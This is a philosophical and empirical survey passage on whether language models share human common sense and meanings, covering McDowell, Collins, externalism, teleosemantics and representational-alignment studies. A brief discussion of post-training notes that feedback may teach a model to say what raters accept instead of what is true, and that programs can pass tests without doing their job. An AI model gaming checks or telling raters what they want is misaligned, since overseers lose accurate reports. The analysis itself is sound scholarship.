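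McDowell does not discuss machines, but his argument applies to them. If no formula or finite set of examples settles the next case, a learner that does not share our reactions has no particular reason to judge it as we do. The argument is weakest where it moves from shared reactions to a shared life. McDowell shows that people must be disposed to find the same things similar, but a learner might get this disposition without living as we do. A child relies on human nature to learn from few examples. A language model has no human nature, but it has an enormous number of examples, including countless cases in which people wrote that something was or was not the same, or was or was not kind. These examples do not logically determine the next case, but the model may still be disposed to settle it as people would.

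McDowell also makes it harder to separate judgement from motive. He imagines a person who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. To this person, the friend's trouble is what matters, and the party no longer counts as a reason to stay away. On McDowell's view, someone who knows the same facts but goes to the party anyway does not fully see the situation as the kind person does, because a competing desire clouds their view. If he is right, a system that predicted what kind people would do, but was not moved to do it, would lack part of their judgement as well as their motive. His opponents reply that the two people see the situation the same way and differ only in what they want.

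McDowell holds that we understand a virtuous person's outlook essentially from within. In a footnote, he allows that people can appreciate what it is like to be inside a way of thinking they don't share, provided that it has enough affinity with their own. Historians and novelists depend on this possibility. A model trained on human writing might have such an affinity, or it might only have learned to reproduce what people with the affinity would write.

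### Collins on living in society

The sociologist Harry Collins puts more weight on society than on the individual's body. In *Embedded or embodied?*, a review of a later edition of Dreyfus's book, he accepts Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but objects that Dreyfus left science and mathematics out of his analysis of culture. Collins thinks Dreyfus thereby drew a false line between formal knowledge, which Dreyfus thought suited computers, and informal knowledge, which he thought did not. McDowell's treatment of "add 2" supports Collins here, since it makes formal knowledge depend on shared reactions too.

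In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins argued that no computer would become fluent in a natural language, or pass a demanding Turing test, unless it was fully embedded in normal human society. In a Turing test, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Collins starts from the premise that human intelligence is collective or, as he later put it, a property of societies, not of individuals. People draw on it by living and talking with others, which is also how they learn when it is acceptable to break a rule. Language and customs keep changing. A machine outside society would therefore miss what its members take for granted, and a skilled judge would identify it as a machine.

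Language models have led Collins to revise part of this. Collins (2025), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, acknowledges startling improvements in how machines handle language, and thinks they might keep up with changes in human knowledge by learning from the internet. He regards their training as much closer to human socialisation than that of earlier programs. But he says that ChatGPT has no moral compass, because it makes things up as fluently as it states facts. The complaint is fair, but it isn't enough to show that a model lacks a social life, since some people with full social lives also lie fluently, and developers can reduce fabrication by further training.

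Collins's better argument concerns knowledge that people pass on by talking. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) compare how models gather data with how scientists build knowledge. They return to a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had decided to ignore a fringe paper. Collins has long held that such decisions depend on what specialists learn from one another in conversation, including whose work deserves attention. Much of this never gets into print, so a person or model with only the published papers might mistake the fringe paper for an ordinary contribution. Families and workplaces also have unwritten knowledge, such as which relatives shouldn't be seated together.

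### Learning social life from its records

The main reply to all these arguments is that people have written down so much of their social life that a model can learn its norms without taking part in it. A model can learn to judge relevance in the same way. Suppose a story mentions on its first page that a guest is allergic to nuts, and ten pages later the host brings in a cake. The model will predict the next paragraph better if it picks out the allergy from everything else on those ten pages, so it can learn to do this without anyone writing a rule for it.

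Heylighen connects this with the frame problem. He argues that nobody can list all the criteria that matter even when buying an ordinary product, such as price, safety, beauty, reliability and the effort of getting it home. People are unaware of many of the values they rely on. An intelligence without such values would face a vast number of possibilities and have no way to narrow them down. In his view, language models avoid this because they absorb human values along with human knowledge, which lets them focus on what is relevant.

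Language models offer a good answer to the regress that Dreyfus described. A model uses all the preceding words together, with the effect of each depending on the rest, instead of identifying the context by one explicit rule and then looking up another rule for the next step. In that respect it has what the Dreyfus brothers called know-how. The philosophical puzzle remains, however, and some philosophers argue that neural networks face their own frame problem. We can observe that a model usually picks out the relevant facts and still be unable to explain how it does so or predict when it will fail.

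Anyone making this reply also has to concede something to Collins, because so much is never written down. A model can read a thousand complaints about guests who stay too late, but people rarely record the small signs a host uses to tell a particular friend that it is time to go. The model also can't try leaving at the wrong moment and see the host's face.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that the debate about large models as intelligent agents is fundamentally misconceived. If so, both sides ask the wrong question when they compare a model with a person. The paper compares these models with writing, print and internet search, which give people access to information that others have created. It also compares them with markets and state bureaucracies, which reorganise and transform information so that many people can coordinate.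 On this view, common sense belongs to the people who wrote the texts and a language model passes it on in a new form, so asking whether the model shares it makes no more sense than asking whether a library does.

The cultural-technology view explains well why a system with no childhood can give good advice about children. It also raises the questions of whose customs a model passes on and what gets lost. But it covers pretraining better than post-training. Unlike a library, a model can plan a journey and book another hotel if the first is full. Developers now reward models for completing tasks like this, and a model can find ways to complete them that no person ever wrote down. Its common sense may have come from other people, as most of ours did, but we still need to ask how well it uses that common sense when it acts.

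Anthropic combines the two ideas in its constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document that describes the character the company wants its model to have. It presents Claude as a new kind of entity that has been deeply shaped by the collective record of human civilisation and need not feel like an outsider to that civilisation. Farrell and colleagues would presumably accept that the record shaped Claude but reject the idea that a model could feel like an outsider or an insider. Anthropic also uses the document in training, so Claude may describe itself this way only because it has learned to, which makes its agreement weak evidence that the description is true.

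### Which predictions failed

Dreyfus made testable claims about what machines would be able to do. In 1972 he sorted intelligent activities into four areas and listed the kinds of program that could handle each. For the last area, which included solving riddles, recognising varied and distorted patterns, and translating a natural language by understanding it in context, he wrote "None". He thought it impossible in principle to reproduce such adult behaviour directly on a digital computer. As far as we can tell, he added, a machine that could use a natural language would need a body to be at home in the world. Digital computers without bodies now do all of these things. Heylighen even calls the answers of language models virtually indistinguishable from those of an intelligent person with very wide expertise.

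Dreyfus was attacking programs that people wrote by hand, and he was largely right about them. Decades of work on explicit facts and rules did not produce common sense, and the systems that eventually did much better learn from examples. This defends his argument about the regress of contexts, but not his claim that common sense requires a body, or what he and his brother wrote in 1988, which was about networks that learn. Language models extend what they have learned to new cases in ways that people usually find reasonable, without having needs, emotions or a body that can get hurt.

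The brothers' defenders might say that needs and bodies are still involved, because the people who wrote the training text had them. That is plausible, but it is a different claim, because it requires only that someone has lived a human life, not that the machine has. They could also say that models do not yet generalise quite as people do, and tests of everyday judgement give this some support. But the gap is much smaller than the 1988 argument led us to expect.

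Collins's prediction about fluency has also failed, unless training on text counts as being embedded in society. His recent comparison of training with socialisation leans towards this view, but if he accepted it fully, his thesis would amount to little more than the claim that a machine must learn from people somehow, which few of his opponents ever denied. The argument about unwritten knowledge is more useful because it leads to a prediction that could still turn out false. Models should do worse than well-informed newcomers on questions that a community settles by talking, and do better once someone writes the answers down.

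Claims about understanding are harder to test. McDowell describes a person counting by twos who reaches 1000 and continues correctly with 1002, 1004, but no longer feels that this is going on in the same way, as if habit had replaced reason. An observer would notice nothing wrong. If this person has lost part of what it takes to understand a rule, correct answers cannot prove that a model has that part. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that the better models become at mimicking human language, the more prone people are to see them as humanlike. He recommends particular care with words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks".

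Yet right answers are also most of our evidence that other people understand. A defender of Wittgenstein or McDowell can reply that we interpret other people's answers against a background of shared life. When a guest says that the cake should stay, we believe she understands because we know she has been hungry, has owned a fridge and has had a host be cross with her. None of this is true of a language model, so we have less reason to believe it understands when it gives the same answer. This position is reasonable, but if someone holds that no performance could ever make up for the missing background, evidence about models can no longer support or refute their claim, and they have to defend it as a theory of what understanding is.

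Giving good answers also does not make a model answerable to other people, which is part of living among them. The guest who throws out the cake will be embarrassed, will hear about it again and may not be invited back, because she belongs to a group whose members hold one another to their expectations. A model that gives the same bad advice can apologise, but most current systems start the next conversation as if nothing had happened. Developers could change some of this by giving systems a lasting memory, a body or a regular place in a household. If taking part in social life matters for performance as well as for understanding, such systems should make fewer social mistakes than equally capable models that have learned about it only from text.

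## Can an AI's words and concepts mean what ours mean?

A language model that advises a host to save the leftover cake may not mean what a friend would mean by the same words. Many theories in metasemantics, the study of what makes a word or an inner state mean what it means, appeal to history. Some require a word to descend from earlier uses of it, and others require an inner state to have come about through evolution or learning. If such a theory is right, an AI could lack our concepts because of its past, however well it talks. But it might already have enough of the right past, because its words came from us.

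### Agreeing on every case so far

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to pose a puzzle about prediction, but it also raises one about meaning. *AI and Alien Languages* (Eklund) defines a thing as grue if it is green and observed before a future time t, or blue and not observed before t. Here, t is the start of 2030. Suppose Anna uses "green" as we do and Ben uses the same word to mean grue.

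| Stone | First observed | Anna's description | Ben's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald | 2025 | "green" | "green" |
| Sapphire | 2025 | "not green" | "not green" |
| Emerald | 2031 | "green" | "not green" |
| Sapphire | 2031 | "not green" | "green" |

Until 2030, every stone anyone can show them belongs in the first two rows, so they never disagree. Asking them about the future doesn't help. Both have seen only emeralds they call "green", and both predict that emeralds dug up in 2031 will be "green" too, though Anna expects green stones and Ben expects blue ones.

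Ben's concept looks contrived because its definition mentions a date, but he can make the same complaint about Anna's. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. Then a thing is green if it is grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t. Which concept needs a date depends on the words we start from. People all start from "green", perhaps because of the shared sense of what is simple that the Dreyfus brothers described. A network that learns from text might not have that sense.

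A language model that has agreed with us so far could still differ from us on a new case, like McDowell's pupil, who continued a number series correctly up to 1000 and then went wrong. Suppose we describe social situations by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the guest is a relative and whether it is late. This gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible situations. If a model has agreed with us about what is rude in 1,000 of them, there are still 2²⁴ ways to classify the other 24, so nearly 17 million concepts fit its answers so far. Training does not pick among these at random, and most of them are too irregular for a network to settle on. But a pattern that a network learns easily may be one that no person would think of.

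When a model gives an answer that no person would give, we can say either that it meant something different by a word or that it meant what we mean and made a mistake. We can't tell which from its answers alone, so philosophers look for something else that fixes the meaning.

### Words that descend from ours

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded many philosophers that a word's meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, a view called externalism. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate it with a student called Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. The sentence wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts it to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is actually true of Gödel.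 His word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to Peano himself. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about Peano or anyone else.

Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical makeup, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Even so, our word referred to H₂O and theirs to XYZ, because those were the liquids each community had been talking about. Putnam also pointed out that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. They still refer to beeches when they say "beech", because they use the word for whatever tree the experts use it for.

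Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to a model that learns from the same sentence as Luke. The words in its training text have histories that connect them to things, whether or not the model has access to those histories. This is their reply to critics who say that a model receives only the shapes of words, and that nobody could get from shapes to things. A model that has never tasted an apple can still refer to apples, provided it belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "apple" goes back to apples. Mandelkern and Linzen take the model's ordinary way of conversing as some evidence that it does belong, though they don't claim to have proved it. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a related point in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*. If a chain of communication determines what a word is about, we can't find this out just by examining a network's calculations.

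Many philosophers think that reference also requires an intention. Kripke was one of them, as Grindrod (2024) notes in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. If the chain of earlier uses were enough to fix reference, someone who named a dog after Castro would refer to the Cuban leader every time they called the dog. Kripke therefore required speakers to intend to use a name for whatever the people before them used it for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that small children refer to things without thinking about reference at all, so at most a speaker needs an implicit intention to go along with the community. They leave open whether a model can have one. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but doubts that reference can do without intentions. A person can intend to refer to a thing while knowing nothing about its nature, so although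 Luke's case shows that reference requires very little knowledge, it does not show that reference requires no intention.

Grindrod looks for a theory that doesn't require speakers to intend to use a name as others do. He starts from the work of Gareth Evans, who had criticised Kripke for requiring this. Evans's counterexample was "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he heard and used the name for the island, though he presumably intended to use it as others did. Evans later explained names by a shared practice, in which a community keeps a body of information about each named thing. Producers deal with the thing directly and add to the information, while consumers only pick it up and pass it on. Consumers can still use a name in the fullest sense, as we all do with the names of the dead.

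Grindrod argues that, on this account, language models are consumers of every name they use. They store the information that goes with the names and can rephrase it or expand on it, but they never encounter the things themselves, so they depend on people who do. This seems a sensible middle position, though a model that reads instruments or runs experiments would arguably become a producer for some names. Evans also required speakers to show that they intended to join in a particular practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later parts of a conversation might settle which of two meanings a word had.

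Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that his words refer to things outside the chamber, though he has never perceived them. The example is good evidence that reference doesn't require perception. But Izzy has a human brain and wants to get out, and that may be part of why we believe he means what he writes.

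On an externalist view, if Ben defers to other English speakers, his word "green" means green, and he will be wrong about emeralds in 2031. Likewise, if a model took the word "harm" from us, its word could refer to harm even if the model misapplied it in a new situation. Common sense also requires applying words correctly. People who cannot tell an elm from a beech can talk about beeches, but we wouldn't rely on them to identify one. Mandelkern and Linzen address only whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

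### Functions, Swampman and training

Other theories begin with inner states. Teleosemantics, whose chief defenders include Ruth Millikan, holds that an inner state represents something because of its function, which comes from a history of selection or learning. In a standard example, a frog shoots out its tongue at a speck of dirt. Frogs evolved to catch flies, so we can say that this frog has mistaken the dirt for a fly. It is hard to explain such mistakes without functions, because something can carry information without being capable of error, as smoke carries information about fire.

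Donald Davidson invented the usual test case for theories that make thought and meaning depend on the past. Lightning destroys Davidson as he stands in a swamp and, by chance, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and talks as he did. If thought requires an evolutionary past, Swampman has no thoughts and his words mean nothing. Davidson accepted that the copy would not mean anything, since it had never learned its words or met the friends it seemed to recognise. Eklund thinks this result is arguably unwelcome, and that a general theory of meaning has to cover Swampman as well as us.

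A language model is nearly the opposite of Swampman, who has a human body and human needs but no past. The model has no body, but it has a training history full of human talk. Anyone who is sure that Swampman means what we mean must give less weight to history and more to how a creature works now, and this does not help the case that the model means what we mean. Eklund points out that we credit Swampman with thoughts because he is so deeply similar to us. We might talk of an AI system's thoughts only because it is useful to do so.

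Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can give a model the history that teleosemantics requires. They start from Stevan Harnad's puzzle about a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters. Adding pictures and sensations would not by itself solve the problem, because they too have to be about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network that learns to predict recordings of everything millions of people have sensed and done. That network would still know the world only through other people's dealings with it. They conclude that having a body or images is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to solve the problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that the problem remains unsolved but agrees that the link from representations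 to things is what matters.

Some philosophers would deny that such a link is necessary. They think a word gets its meaning from its inferential and other relations to other words, which requires no particular history, and language models handle those relations very well. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this may be true of words such as "and" or "therefore". They reject it for most words, because indefinitely many networks of representations are equally coherent, and something has to connect ours to this world rather than another.

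They accept two requirements. A representation must carry information about its object, and its history must have given it a function that it can fail to perform. Text meets the first, since people write in response to the world. Few of us have been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because other people have told us about it. The second is harder for a model to meet. Pretraining gives the model the function of predicting the next token, and a prediction succeeds if it matches the text, even when the text is false. If a travel writer wrongly called Sydney the capital of Australia, "Sydney" was the right prediction.

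Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training supplies the missing function. When raters judge a model's answers partly by whether they are true, the model acquires the function of stating facts. A false answer then misrepresents the world in the same way the frog misrepresents the dirt. They suggest that a user may also give a model a standard of correctness for a task by showing it an example.

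Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage of training should make the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote impressive text before it had any such training. But if meaning depends on history, performance cannot settle the matter, since Swampman performs perfectly without any history. Post-training has also become a larger part of how developers make models.

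It is harder to say which function the feedback creates. Raters reward answers they believe are true, so "say what is true" and "say what a rater will accept" lead to the same answer when the raters know the facts and to different answers when they don't. This is Anna and Ben's problem again, because both functions fit every reward so far. Rewarding completed tasks helps a little, since whether a program crashes doesn't depend on what raters believe, but a program can pass its tests without doing its job.

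Grindrod uses Millikan's theory of language to argue that pretraining alone can give a language model's words meaning. Millikan holds that speakers keep using a word, and hearers keep responding to it in the same way, because this suits both of them. She calls this the word's stabilising function. A word then gets its meaning from its line of descent, whatever the speaker has in mind. A new use belongs to that line if the word's function helps to explain why it was produced again. The ants' marks fail this test, and so does the output of a simple program that always picks the word most likely to follow the last one. Grindrod thinks a language model passes, because pretraining makes it sensitive to the reasons why people used each word where they did.

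He admits that the explanation works differently for people. A host says "Careful, the plate's hot" to keep the guests from touching it. A model that has only been pretrained produces the same words because people have written them in similar contexts. The warning's function helps explain both utterances, but it helps explain the model's only through what other people were trying to do.

### Meanings that we don't have

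An AI system might also mean something by its outputs that we cannot express. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) distinguishes familiar contents from alien ones. Doctors who use a system to classify tumours are asking whether a tumour is malignant or benign, so they need its output to mean one or the other. Other uses may require concepts that nobody has yet. Suppose people in a town are dying younger for unknown reasons, and researchers give a data-mining system medical files, weather reports, crime records and traffic data. The system singles out a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor may be a known disease or one we haven't named, but it may also cut across "disease", "violence" and every other category we have.

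In that example we at least know that the system is sorting things into kinds. Cappelen and Dever go further with a system that makes maps and is free to improve its methods. Its maps may use a strange geometry, combine space, time and politics, and contain symbols that mean nothing on their own. Eventually, people might not recognise them as maps. Even when a system's output is in English, that doesn't prove it means what we would mean. If GPT-3 meant anything, they say, it might have used our sentences to express something that is neither true nor false, such as a constraint on probabilities.

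We cannot translate such contents if we have nothing to translate them into. Cappelen and Dever propose two other ways to communicate, which they call bridging and integration. To build a bridge, we look for a content of our own that is similar to the alien one or captures part of it, as a description captures part of what a painting shows. Otherwise we can look for something that does the same job. For example, a person who shouts "ouch" is expressing pain rather than reporting it, but a listener who takes the shout as "I am in pain" will understand well enough.

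Integration means adopting the alien concept ourselves. We could introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever feature makes the system's red light flash. But this would give us little more than a label, like a word for whatever a line of Greek means when we know no Greek. We would want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, as "beech" means beeches even for people who rely on experts to identify them. Cappelen and Dever aren't sure that we can defer to an AI as we defer to experts, because deferring to someone may involve thinking that they know more, and an AI may not know anything. We could perhaps acquire the concept by joining the interactions among the AI's users, if those give the AI's states their content, but we might never manage to if the content depends on conventions of trust and truthfulness.

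They apply bridging to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that no robot may harm a human being. If an AI lacks the concept of harm, we might look for one of its own concepts that depends on facts about human flourishing. This may be the best we could do, but Ben's case is a reason for caution, because a concept can match ours in every case we have checked and still differ in an important case we haven't.

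The facts that give an AI's outputs their meaning could be alien too. Much of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the way this archive stores text might help determine what the model means by "snow is white". They add that not just anything can determine meaning. If Alex claims that quartz crystals in his pet rock make it say that it's snowing, we have no reason to believe him. To tell a serious proposal from Alex's, they ask what meaning is for. People use names to pass on information about distant things that they track imperfectly, and a chain of earlier uses suits this purpose better than the descriptions in any one speaker's head.

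The purposes meaning serves depend on our way of life. We perceive things, follow objects over time, trade information and act on evidence, and all of this could have been different. Cappelen and Dever are therefore fairly optimistic about understanding Wittgenstein's talking lion, which resembles us in many of these respects, and more doubtful about the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*. They judge that AI systems lack appetites, fears and bodies but are built from neural networks, sort things much as we do and exist to answer our questions. They call such systems fundamentally different from us but not alien. This makes understanding a matter of degree, although they don't say how much similarity would be enough.

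Eklund thinks the label "alien language" covers too many different things. A language with words like "grue" has odd predicates, but they are still predicates, so he does not count it as alien. In his view, an alien language would build its sentences from something other than names, predicates and the like, or would describe the world without having sentences that can be true or false. He thinks such languages are possible, mainly because he has found no good argument against them.

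According to Eklund, the way a language looks can mislead us about whether it is alien. "Socrates Plato" looks like nonsense, but speakers could adopt a rule that putting two names together means that they name the same person, and then it wouldn't be alien at all. A network's ordinary English, on the other hand, might have an alien structure underneath if networks process language very differently from people. Eklund offers this only as speculation, and sees no reason why a general-purpose learner couldn't learn human language with its actual structure. A language that AI systems developed among themselves would give more cause for doubt.

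Eklund also objects to how Cappelen and Dever explain one level of theory by another. If something must explain why a chain of uses determines meaning, something must explain that as well, and the explanations never end. He would prefer one general theory of meaning for all possible languages, with narrower theories for particular ones. The general theory could then cover both AI systems and people, even if different facts give their words meaning.

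The small differences in meaning that Eklund sets aside may matter most for common sense. People would soon notice if they couldn't work out what would make an AI's sentences true. But an AI could advise hosts for years before anyone noticed that its concept of rudeness covered slightly different behavior from ours.

### Davidson on minds that nobody could translate

Davidson's account of interpretation led him to doubt that a wholly alien mind is possible. He imagined a radical interpreter, who has no dictionary and can observe only which sentences people accept and in what circumstances. If they accept a sentence whenever it rains, the interpreter may guess that it is about rain. But this works only if they are usually right about the weather. The interpreter therefore has to assume that the speakers' beliefs are mostly true and consistent, an assumption called the principle of charity.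 On Davidson's view, what people mean is just what such an interpreter could in principle find out.

In his 1974 essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme", Davidson asks what could show that some creatures have a language we cannot translate at all. We might say that their sentences fit the facts, which means that most of them are true. But he thinks we can't understand what it is for a sentence to be true without some idea of what it says, and once we have that idea we have begun translating. So anything that convinced us we could never translate their noises would also undermine our reason for calling those noises a language.

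Davidson allows for smaller differences, but thinks we can find them only against a background of agreement. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, which is a similar boat with its rear mast in a slightly different place. He may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from us. We can consider both explanations because we agree with him about boats, masts and almost everything else.

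Cappelen and Dever make two replies to the claim, which they take from an earlier paper of Davidson's, that an interpreter can always find a translation. One is that we could recognise an activity as intelligent, and see that it sorts objects into categories, without having matching categories ourselves. That seems true of the data-mining system, but we understand its purpose and can describe the patients, birds and weather that it groups together. Davidson can accept a mismatch like this within a large area of agreement. The map-maker is a better counterexample, but once its maps have become wholly incomprehensible, Davidson can ask why we should still believe that they represent anything.

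Their other reply, which they consider more important, is that an interpreter needs something to work with, such as beliefs, desires or rational actions, and AI systems may have none of these. Davidson could accept this too and conclude that the systems mean nothing. To resist him, Cappelen and Dever need another source of meaning. They suggest that, because people make these systems to serve human desires, we might interpret them through their relation to us. This is plausible for a tumour classifier but would be less plausible for an AI that had begun to pursue its own goals.

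Davidson's argument doesn't count against language models, since people interpret their English easily. But it doesn't show that a model's concepts are the same as ours either, because a model could agree with us about nearly everything and still have a few concepts like Ben's. Davidson's Swampman example shows that he also required a speaker to have learned words through dealings with the things they stand for, even if an interpreter can make sense of the speaker's sentences today. A model that has learned only from text has had no such dealings.

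### What each theory implies for a language model

The table lists what each theory requires and what follows for a model that has learned from text.

| What fixes meaning | History required | Can a language model share our meanings? |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's intentions | None in principle | Only if it can have intentions |
| Relations among words | None | Yes, as far as it has learned the relations |
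| Chains of use in a community | Yes, the word's | Yes, if it belongs to the community |
| Evans's naming practices, without intentions | Yes, the practice's | Yes, as a consumer |
| Millikan's functions of words | Yes, the word's | Probably, after pretraining alone |
| Functions from evolution only | Yes, the species' | No |
| Functions from learning or selection | Yes, the system's own | Depends on training, and perhaps on post-training |
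| Davidson's interpretation | Yes, past contact with things | Doubtful if it has learned only from text |

Only a theory that requires biological evolution for meaning rules out every AI because of its ancestry, and Swampman is a problem for that theory too. An AI could have the kind of history the other historical theories require, either by adopting human words or by going through the right training.

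Theories of meaning can disagree about a single sentence. Suppose a network that has only been pretrained writes "Put the cake in the fridge", and so does the assistant that developers later make from it. If words inherit their meaning from earlier users, both sentences are about a fridge. If meaning requires a function that only feedback about the world can supply, the assistant's sentence may have a meaning that the network's lacks. If meaning depends on the speaker's intentions, perhaps neither sentence means anything. Whichever theory is right, a model that shares our word "fridge" may classify things differently from us, and researchers can find that out only by testing it.

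## Do language models group and describe things as people do?

Psychologists can compare two people's concepts by finding out which things each person treats as alike. A child who groups whales with sharks and a biologist who groups them with dogs may both recognize a whale, but they classify animals differently. Researchers now give language models the same tests to measure representational alignment, the degree to which two systems treat the same things as similar and different.

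### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at three things and picks the one least like the other two. The third thing provides context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. If the third thing is a table, the tomato and milk go together because both are food. If the third thing is wine, some people will pair the wine with the milk and leave out the tomato.

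Much of this research uses THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects. These form just over a billion possible triplets, which is too many to test in full. Psychologists have collected 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people. An algorithm then places each object in a space with dozens of dimensions, with objects closer together if people tend to pair them. Most of the dimensions are easy to name. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 of them, with labels such as "food-related", "metallic or artificial" and "red".

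People often disagree about which item in a triplet to leave out. If 60 out of 100 people leave out the tomato, a model that always gives the same answer can match at most 60 of them. Averaged over many triplets, the highest possible score, which researchers call the human ceiling, is about 67 per cent, according to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022). Guessing gives 33 per cent, so a model that scores 60 per cent is about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

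### Comparing two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis compares whole sets of concepts. Researchers describe each concept with a list of numbers, such as ratings, and calculate the distance between every pair. They do this once for people and once for the model, then correlate the two tables of distances. A correlation of 1 means the distances in the two tables rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

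Suppose that people and a model rate four things for smell and taste on a scale from 0 to 5.

| | People (smell, taste) | Model (smell, taste) |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 3, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Bread | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Rose | 5, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Fork | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

For people, the distance between cake and rose is √((3 − 5)² + (5 − 1)²) = √20, or about 4.5. Four things make six pairs, which we can rank from closest to furthest apart.

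| Pair | People's distance (rank) | Model's distance (rank) | Rank difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake and bread | 1.4 (1) | 2.0 (1) | 0 |
| Bread and rose | 3.2 (2) | 4.2 (3) | 1 |
| Cake and rose | 4.5 (3) | 5.8 (6) | 9 |
| Rose and fork | 5.1 (4) | 5.1 (5) | 1 |
| Bread and fork | 5.7 (5) | 2.8 (2) | 9 |
| Cake and fork | 5.8 (6) | 4.5 (4) | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 24. For n = 6 pairs, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 24 ÷ (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 144 ÷ 210, or about 0.31. This is low mainly because the model puts the fork too close to the bread. For smell alone or taste alone, the model's ratings correlate with people's at about 0.9. Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different figures and both be correct.

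The human ceiling also depends on whether we compare individuals or groups. Averaging cancels out people's quirks, so two large panels agree much better than two people do. If two individuals correlate at r, then by a standard formula two panels of n people should correlate at nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.25 and panels of 30, this gives 0.91. Individuals can therefore disagree a great deal even when the ceiling is 0.91.

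### How models group objects

Models do well at grouping everyday objects. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from language models, including some that also take pictures as input. They used these judgements to build a 66-dimensional map of the objects in the THINGS database. The objects clustered much as they do for people, and most of the dimensions were easy to interpret. The map also matched patterns of activity in human brain areas that respond to bodies, places and faces. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts of objects share fundamental features with ours but are not identical.

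Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of asking it questions. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used LLaMA3-70B's internal vectors to predict which object people would leave out. The accuracy of these predictions stayed below the human ceiling, and the model's concepts differed from people's on dimensions that depend on appearance.

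Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, wanted to know which features of a model make its concepts more human-like. They chose 128 of the THINGS objects and asked 77 openly available models questions such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or to a car. This is a slightly different question from the one people had answered, but they checked that both versions produce comparable maps. Each model gave 35,000 answers. To compare its map with the human one, they rotated, resized and shifted it until the two fitted as closely as possible, then calculated

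R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain) ÷ (total variation in the human map).

Models trained to follow instructions, a part of post-training, matched people better than models with only pretraining. Studdiford and colleagues repeated the analysis with 213 words for emotions and got similar results. Among the objects, furniture and containers matched better than animals and food. Concrete objects and typical members of a category also matched better, while words with several meanings matched worse.

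Surprisingly, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched people less well in the study than some open models that scored much lower on a test of difficult reasoning. Another surprise was that fastText, an older and far smaller system that gives each word one fixed vector, did notably well. This suggests that a good part of how people group common objects can be recovered from which words appear near each other. That helps explain why a model can do well on the task, but it also makes the task a fairly easy test of whether the model shares our concepts.

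A model may not have one stable set of concepts. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) mapped the same concepts by three methods: listing features, judging triplets and rating pairs for similarity. People's three maps largely agreed. The map from the model's feature lists explained 89 per cent of the variation in the map from people's feature lists, but the map from its pair ratings explained only 32 per cent. The models in that study are now old, and current ones may not be as inconsistent. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any conclusion about a model's concepts that rests on a single task.

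Grouping things also involves choosing how much detail to discard, which is the subject of *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025). Suppose a kitchen contains eight equally likely objects. Identifying one takes three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. If we sort them into food and utensils, four of each, naming the group takes only one bit, but someone who hears "food" doesn't know whether to expect a cake or an onion. Two systems could put the same things in the food group and still differ in how much detail they keep about them, such as the fact that bread is a more typical food than capers. Testing only which things belong together will miss some of these differences.

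### Rating what people sense, do and feel

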